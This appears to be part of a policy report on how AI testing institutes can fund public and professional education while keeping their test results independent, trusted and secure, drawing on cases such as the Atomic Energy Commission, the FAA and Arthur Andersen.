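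Public warnings should be free, because people who have not heard about cloned voices will not pay to learn about them, and each extra reader costs the institute almost nothing.

The law also has to specify who keeps the income. American agencies generally have to pass their receipts to the Treasury unless Congress allows them to keep the money, so an institute without that permission would lose the income from its work. NIST already funds its laboratory accreditation programme with fees from the laboratories, which drafters could use as an American example.

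### Money and credits from AI companies

AI companies have begun to support public projects in Britain, including the planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. The government is contributing £100 million to the lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic are offering up to £200 million in credits for the use of their models. None of this is money for the testing institute, whose extra £120 million the Treasury lists separately.

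Credits are worth less than the same amount of cash. They cannot pay a scientist's salary, and they cost the company only the computing that the lab uses, which may be much less than the list price. A scientist with free access to one company's model also has little reason to try a rival's, and after three years the lab may have built its software around the free one. When the credits run out, the lab must pay full price or rebuild its software. Credits could still be a good bargain for a lab that needs enormous amounts of computing.

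Accepting computing credits from an AI developer would be a poor bargain for most training courses, which need little computing. Twenty people testing a small open-weight model for a week might use a few thousand pounds' worth of it. Credits would cover that but would not reduce the main cost, which is the testers' time. The students would also learn to test the donor's models best, although their future clients may use others.

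The smaller example is OpenAI's gift of £1 million to The King's Trust, a youth charity. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Backs UK Youth AI Training With £1 Million Donation* reports that the money will support practical AI lessons and recognised qualifications for up to 25,000 young people over 18 months. Those outside education, employment or training have priority. If all 25,000 take part, the gift comes to £40 a person, which is very little for a course that leads to a qualification, so the charity will probably need other money too.

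The gift has clear advantages. The charity knows how to reach these young people, which a testing institute does not. The charity is also asking businesses, technical experts and young people which skills to teach, so it is not relying only on the donor's view. OpenAI may gain some future customers, but unemployed young people who learn to use AI benefit more than the company does.

Even so, the arrangement would be a poor way to fund a permanent course. After 18 months the charity must persuade OpenAI to give again, find another donor or stop. A company can stop giving for reasons that have nothing to do with the course, such as a fall in its share price or a new head of public affairs. One million pounds is a small sum for OpenAI, but it is more than the yearly cost of the whole training programme in the Australian example. An institute that accepted such a gift would depend on a decision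 that mattered much less to the company than to itself.

If a government wants the industry to pay for training, a levy is better than donations. The law could require large developers to contribute according to their revenue, and a finance ministry or research funder could distribute the money. The companies could not choose the course or withdraw their money because they disliked it. Britain's main financial regulator is funded by compulsory fees from the firms it oversees. A levy takes longer to arrange, since it needs legislation and the companies will argue about the rate, but it could support a programme for many years.

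### When a duty comes without money

Legislators can add a teaching duty to a bill in one sentence, but carrying it out takes money. Obernolte raised this problem when he told the House committee that the American institute would have too many responsibilities for $20 million a year.

A larger budget may not solve the problem if the list of duties also grows. The committee bill started with seven duties and $20 million a year, or about $2.9 million per duty. The discussion draft has 27 duties and $100 million, or about $3.7 million per duty, so five times as much money would provide only 30 per cent more for each. If the draft became law while the appropriation stayed at $10 million, the average would be $370,000, which might pay for one senior specialist and some computing. These averages are crude, since testing models costs far more than holding two meetings a year.

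A director given a new duty but no new money will usually look for the cheapest way to comply. If the law requires the institute to "promote understanding" of AI, a recorded lecture on its website may be enough. The lecture takes little time away from testing, but few people learn anything from it, and the legislature may believe it has dealt with the problem. The statute of Spain's AESIA gave it broad education duties, and the agency's first plan assigned three people to the outreach division.

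A more precise duty is harder to satisfy with a video, so the director has to take staff and money from other work. The director will probably cut whatever the ministry is least likely to notice, such as repeating a test to check the first result. An institute in this position may also accept a company's offer to pay for the course, even one it would have refused a year earlier.

Late budgets can delay new training even when the legislature intends to pay for it. The American financial year begins on 1 October, and Congress often misses the date. It then normally passes a temporary law that keeps agencies' funding at the previous year's level and bars them from starting new programmes. If a bill required the institute to open a course within 180 days, the institute might have no legal way to meet the deadline.

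The bill should therefore include an estimate of the duty's cost, and the duty should apply only in years when the legislature provides at least that sum. A drafter could write: "The Institute shall run the course in any year for which the legislature has provided [amount] for that purpose." This wording lets a finance ministry suspend the course by leaving the money out of the budget, but legislators could see and debate that choice, which they cannot do when a director quietly shortens a test.

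## Keeping test results independent and trusted

Almost nobody who reads a testing institute's report can repeat the test, so readers have to decide whether to trust the testers. Teaching can give readers new reasons to doubt the institute. They may suspect that it wants people to like AI, that ministers wrote its lessons, or that its staff tested a model built by engineers they had trained.

### When education turns into promotion

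The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is the classic case of an agency that promoted what it was supposed to check. A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the AEC three jobs: to continue the weapons programme, encourage the new industry and protect the public from its hazards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the third job, describes the three in an official history as "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". The history adds that the AEC tried to keep people safe without burdening the industry so heavily that it stopped growing.

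The AEC also educated the public. It printed free booklets on atomic science, and in 1955 it told people living near its Nevada test site that the best thing they could do about fallout was not to worry. In 1965, scientists updating the AEC's 1957 study of the worst possible reactor accident estimated up to 45,000 deaths, compared with 3,400 in the original. The AEC did not publish the update, and when the papers finally came out in 1973, people who had trusted the booklets had reason to wonder what else the AEC had left out.

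By 1974, according to the NRC, even supporters of nuclear power agreed with its critics that separate agencies should promote and regulate it. That October, President Ford signed the law that split the AEC, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at two of the AEC's successor agencies. The NRC took over safety in January 1975, and a new energy research agency took over most of the AEC's other work. The Senate Committee on Government Operations listed consolidating scattered energy research as the law's first purpose and improving nuclear regulation as its second.

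The split freed the regulator from its duty to promote, but most of the NRC's staff had done the same work at the AEC. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant, the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC. It called for changes in the agency's organisation, procedures and, above all, attitudes. In 1999, *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, by the American watchdog group POGO, accused the NRC of letting serious safety problems go unrepaired for years. A regulator can be slow for other reasons, so this is weaker evidence of a promotional habit than the Commission's finding.

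American aviation had a similar problem. From 1958 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to both promote flying and keep it safe. In February 1996 some FAA staff suggested that ValuJet, a fast-growing low-cost airline, might have to requalify for its licence. In May a ValuJet plane caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. The transport secretary and the head of the FAA assured the public that the airline was safe, but about five weeks later the FAA grounded it.

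Congress removed the duty to promote aviation that October and made safety the FAA's highest priority. But the legislators who agreed the final text explained that they wanted to address a public perception that promotion might conflict with safety, and did not intend to change how the FAA worked. The law still requires the FAA to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics" and, in the same section, to supply schools and colleges with information about aviation.

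The change did not make the FAA less dependent on the companies it oversaw. In 2008 Congress learned that an FAA supervisor had let Southwest Airlines fly dozens of jets that were overdue for crack inspections. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing employees had done much of the design approval on the FAA's behalf, and congressional investigators called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient". But American airline travel became much safer in the decade after 1996, partly because airlines voluntarily shared safety data with the FAA. A regulator can learn a lot from working closely with an industry, as long as it can still act against a company.

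Testing institutes should therefore watch for the promotion of AI becoming part of their work even before it is written into law. In May 2026 NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium, the group of outside organisations formed around the institute, as the NIST AI Consortium. Promoting American AI also became part of the consortium's work, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). The National (2026) reported that NIST said the new name reflected wider goals, including adoption, and would help carry out the president's AI plan. The consortium's six task groups still work on measurement and evaluation, so the change is an early sign of promotion but does not prove that promotion has affected any test.

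Counting results can help show whether an institute's public material favours those that flatter the model. Suppose an institute reports 40 results in a year, half of them unfavourable to the model, and uses ten of them in its public material. If the writers chose without regard to the outcome, about five of the ten should be unfavourable. If only one is, someone outside the institute should ask why.

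The best remedy is to give any work with an adoption target to a business or skills ministry instead of the institute. Testers' findings would then reach teachers more slowly, and the institute would have to pay someone to keep passing them on. Splitting an existing institute in two would cost far more, because each half would need its own director, lawyers and accounts. An institute as small as Australia's could hardly afford that, and the NRC's early years suggest that staff would keep their old habits after a split.

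### When ministers control the message

An institute can avoid promotion and still lose control of the words it uses. In the clearest recent example, the White House's September order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), made "super intelligence" the official American term for AI.

The order covers letters, websites, reports and other public communications, but not the wording of existing laws, regulations or contracts, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The order also asks the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition.

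The administration argues that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the term "artificial intelligence" came into use, and that they increasingly amplify human ingenuity instead of merely imitating it (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Trump called the new term "much more accurate". Elected governments are entitled to choose their own vocabulary, and "artificial intelligence" was never a precise name.

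AI companies were already using "superintelligence," typically for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, but the order applies it to everything that the law calls AI. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the official term more aspirational than accurate.

An article by NASA, the American space agency, shows the effect on teaching material. NASA published *What is AI?* in December 2025 for pupils in grades 5 to 8, roughly ages 10 to 14. It defined artificial intelligence as technology that helps machines have "thinking" abilities similar to humans. The current version, *What is Super Intelligence?*, gives the same definition for "super intelligence", and one of its examples is software that counts tarpaulins on damaged roofs. A pupil who learns this definition and then hears a scientist call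 for a ban on superintelligence may think the scientist wants to ban such software.

NASA's general explainer for adults, which has the same title, is confusing in a different way. In it, the agency says it is changing its wording "as directed", then defines super intelligence by quoting the legal definition of artificial intelligence. Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, reported from internal documents and meeting recordings that senior NASA officials were pushing staff to make the changes faster, and that some employees were worried.

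Other agencies also moved quickly. NIST last edited its main page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the order. Its testing institute's November guidance on measuring how much AI adds to a person's abilities, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), uses the new term in its title. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that the department changed emails, speeches, websites and job titles but left historical records unchanged.

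Use of the new term is still patchy. Giella found that officials had mostly complied, but several departments used both terms, sometimes on the same page. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, who co-wrote one of the bills on the testing institute, predicted that Congress would not adopt the new term for ordinary AI either.

None of these reports suggests that anyone changed a test result. They do show that a president can have public teaching material rewritten within weeks, without needing a new law or the writers' consent. In an earlier case, a NASA employee told 404 Media in early 2025 that staff had to "drop everything" to remove terms related to diversity and inclusion from all public websites by five o'clock. An administration could use the same press offices to soften a warning about an AI model.

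A change to published material with no date, reason or copy of the earlier version is a warning sign. An institute can guard against such changes very cheaply by depositing everything it publishes with a library or university outside government.

Unpublished material is harder to protect. A published release policy can help by fixing in advance when results appear and who sees them first. Britain's Office for National Statistics stopped giving ministers early access to its figures in 2017. A testing institute cannot fully copy this, because the government and the developer need to hear first about a weakness that criminals could use. But the policy can limit how long they may delay publication, and let them reply to a finding but not edit it. Ministers will then sometimes face questions before they have an answer ready, and a minister who dislikes that may try to cut the institute's budget.

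Scientific integrity rules go further by forbidding officials to alter or suppress findings and giving staff a way to complain. An institute needs a senior person to handle complaints, and an investigation can take months. The rules are also weaker when the government they restrain can rewrite them. In May 2025, President Trump told American agencies to undo the previous administration's changes to their integrity policies, and put political appointees in charge of enforcement. A legislature that wants lasting protection should put the right to publish in the institute's founding law and have complaints go to someone the minister cannot dismiss.

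### Teaching a company and then testing its model

The American institute helps companies develop voluntary standards and also tests their models, according to NIST. Both tasks are reasonable, and the institute learns from each, but they can conflict. Suppose a tester teaches a developer's engineers how to check a safeguard and later has to test that safeguard himself. If it fails, people may blame his course. The engineers will also know how he tends to look for weaknesses.

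Accounting firms have faced this conflict too. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts that Andersen's auditors had failed to expose. In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. A public institute that teaches for free has much less to lose than Andersen did, but it still needs developers' goodwill to get early access to models.

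A waiting period that bars staff from testing a developer's models for a year after teaching its engineers would work badly in frontier AI, because there are so few developers. Waiting periods work well in accounting, where there are thousands of clients. In the earlier example, ten of the institute's 30 testers share the teaching of 12 workshops a year, with four at each workshop, so each of the ten teaches about five. If the institute tests models from six developers, and engineers from two of the six attend each workshop at random, a typical teacher will have taught engineers from five of the six by the end of the year. The waiting period would leave a third of the testers with almost nothing to test.

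A simpler approach is to keep developers out of the workshops if the institute tests their products. The institute can reserve the places for officials and outside evaluators, and publish the slides for everyone else. Large developers lose little, since they can train their own engineers. A small company that builds on other firms' models may lose more, and the institute could admit that company's staff if it does not plan to test their products.

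Advice given during a test needs a different rule. Testers who find a weakness will naturally discuss how to repair it, so a second team should test the repair. If an institute has only one team that understands the subject, the second may have to come from a partner institute abroad or an outside evaluator. If the repeat test takes half as long as the original, the total rises from ten weeks to fifteen for a ten-week test.

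If outsiders repeat some of the institute's tests, the ministry can also check whether these safeguards are working by comparing how often the institute missed weaknesses at companies it has advised and at companies it has not. If it misses more at the companies it has advised, it has grown too close to them. Because there are so few frontier developers, this pattern may take years to appear, so the institute should not wait for it before separating its advisory work from its testing.

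### Secrets and dangerous methods in a lesson

A good lesson on testing uses real cases, which contain information that the institute should not reveal. The law may already protect what companies supply in confidence, but the institute has to decide for itself whether to disclose its own test questions or any methods that could help someone do harm.

Test questions lose their value once developers can train on them, so NIST withholds some material. In July, Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the agency would grade models on data that nobody else has. NIST has also announced a "sequestered" testbed where researchers can evaluate systems.

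An institute can measure whether its courses are leaking test answers to models by keeping two sets of tasks of equal difficulty, one for teaching and one that it never shows to anyone. Suppose that over a year new models improve by 20 percentage points on the taught tasks and by 8 on the hidden ones. The extra 12 points are probably due to models having seen the answers, and the institute should stop using the taught tasks to judge models.

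Dangerous methods need more care, because an institute cannot take them back once it has taught them. In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had made a deadly bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets. That December an American advisory board asked two journals to leave key details out of papers on this and similar work. The board changed its mind in March 2012, and the journals published the papers in full. The argument over publication began after the research was complete and Fouchier had described it at the conference. A testing institute should decide what its staff may teach before anyone writes a course.

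The following policy would suit an institute that tests for cyber and biological risks.

| Material | When the institute may teach it |
|---|---|
| General methods, and mistakes its testers have made | At once |
| Old test tasks and their answers | After new tasks have replaced them |
| Current test tasks | Never outside the testing team |
| A working way past a model's safeguards | After the developer has repaired it, or after 90 days without the working details |
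| Information a company supplied in confidence | With the company's consent |
| Steps towards a biological or chemical weapon | Only to officials with security clearance who need it |

The 90-day limit comes from computer security, where Google's researchers usually give a software company that long to repair a flaw before they publish it. The limit may not suit open-weight models, because nobody can repair copies that people have already downloaded. In that case the institute should teach people how to protect themselves without explaining how the attack works.

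A written policy will not cover every question students ask. A student may ask why a model failed at one step of a biology task, and a helpful teacher could supply the missing step without thinking. Teachers should rehearse such questions and be free to decline to answer. If students often ask for details that teachers cannot give, the course is probably too close to the restricted material and should use different cases.

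The policy takes staff time. If two people who do not teach the course each spend half a day on each of its ten lessons, a review takes ten staff-days. Two reviews a year take 20 staff-days, half as many as an ordinary workshop. The policy also makes lessons less current, which weakens the case for having the institute teach them.

### When trained staff leave for industry

In 2025 the British institute advertised research jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 a year, including a special allowance for technical staff. American federal employees on the ordinary pay scale cannot earn more than about $197,000. METR's top salary of $503,000 is about two and a half times either of those maximums, and AI companies can pay even more.

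No institute appears to publish how many of its staff leave each year, so outsiders cannot tell whether teaching leads more of them to leave. It plausibly could, because a tester who runs workshops meets 20 potential employers or colleagues at a time. Suppose an institute has 30 testers who stay for three years on average, so that ten leave each year. If contacts from teaching cut the average stay to two and a half years, 12 will leave. If each replacement needs the equivalent of six months' work to become fully useful, the two extra departures will take up 220 staff-days a year. The twelve workshops took 480 staff-days, so counting the departures would increase the staff time used by the programme by almost half.

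Losing a tester to an outside evaluator is only a partial loss, since the country still has her skills and the institute may need that evaluator's help. A move to a company whose model she has just tested is more worrying, because people may suspect that she went easy on the model to get the job, even if she didn't.

For one year after leaving the government, a senior American bank examiner may not work for a bank that he or she recently examined, but may work for any other. A testing institute could adopt a similar rule, and also require staff to report job talks with a developer and immediately stop testing its models. The rule would deter some applicants, because there are few frontier developers and a tester may have examined most of them. The institute may also have to pay people while they wait, because the rule may be hard to enforce otherwise. Six months on a salary of £100,000 would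 cost £50,000.

An institute should record when its staff leave and where they go, and compare those who taught with those who did not. If those who taught leave sooner, the institute can train university lecturers to run the workshops and keep its own testers on laboratory work. That would remove the testers' extra contact with employers at little cost, though testers who enjoy teaching might then leave for a university.

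### Public support as a protection

One serious argument for an institute to explain itself to the public more is that people who understand its work may defend it. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter made a general version of this argument in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), a history of American agencies. He argued that the agencies that won real freedom from politicians had built a reputation for expertise among many different groups outside government, which made overruling them politically damaging.

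NIST has its own example from when it was called the National Bureau of Standards. A Californian company sold a powder called AD-X2, which it claimed could revive worn-out car batteries. The bureau tested the powder and found it did not work. The company complained to politicians, and in March 1953 the new commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, forced out the bureau's director, Allen Astin. Weeks thought the bureau had given too little weight to the opinion of satisfied customers.

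Scientists across the country protested, hundreds of the bureau's staff threatened to resign, and newspapers covered the story. Weeks let Astin stay on in April and restored him permanently in August. That autumn a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reported that the bureau's tests were sound and the powder was useless.

Astin needed support outside government, and it came mainly from scientists and journalists who could see why the tests mattered. The bureau had not won them over with public courses. The Academy could settle the dispute because it could check the work. This is a reason for an AI testing institute to publish its methods and help outside evaluators understand them. An introductory course for the public would probably do much less to protect its director.

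The US Atomic Energy Commission put a great deal of effort into public education, but it still lost the public's trust once people found out what it had withheld. An institute gains credibility by publishing results that embarrass its own government or a friendly company, and readers have no reason to defend it until they have seen some of those results.

Seeking public support can bias an institute's choice of tests. Frightening results attract more attention than dull ones, so a director who relies on headlines for protection may choose tests likely to produce them. The institute can limit this risk by announcing at the start of each year which kinds of test it will run and publishing a short account of every test, including those in which the model did nothing alarming. Where security prevents publication, the institute should at least disclose that the test took place.
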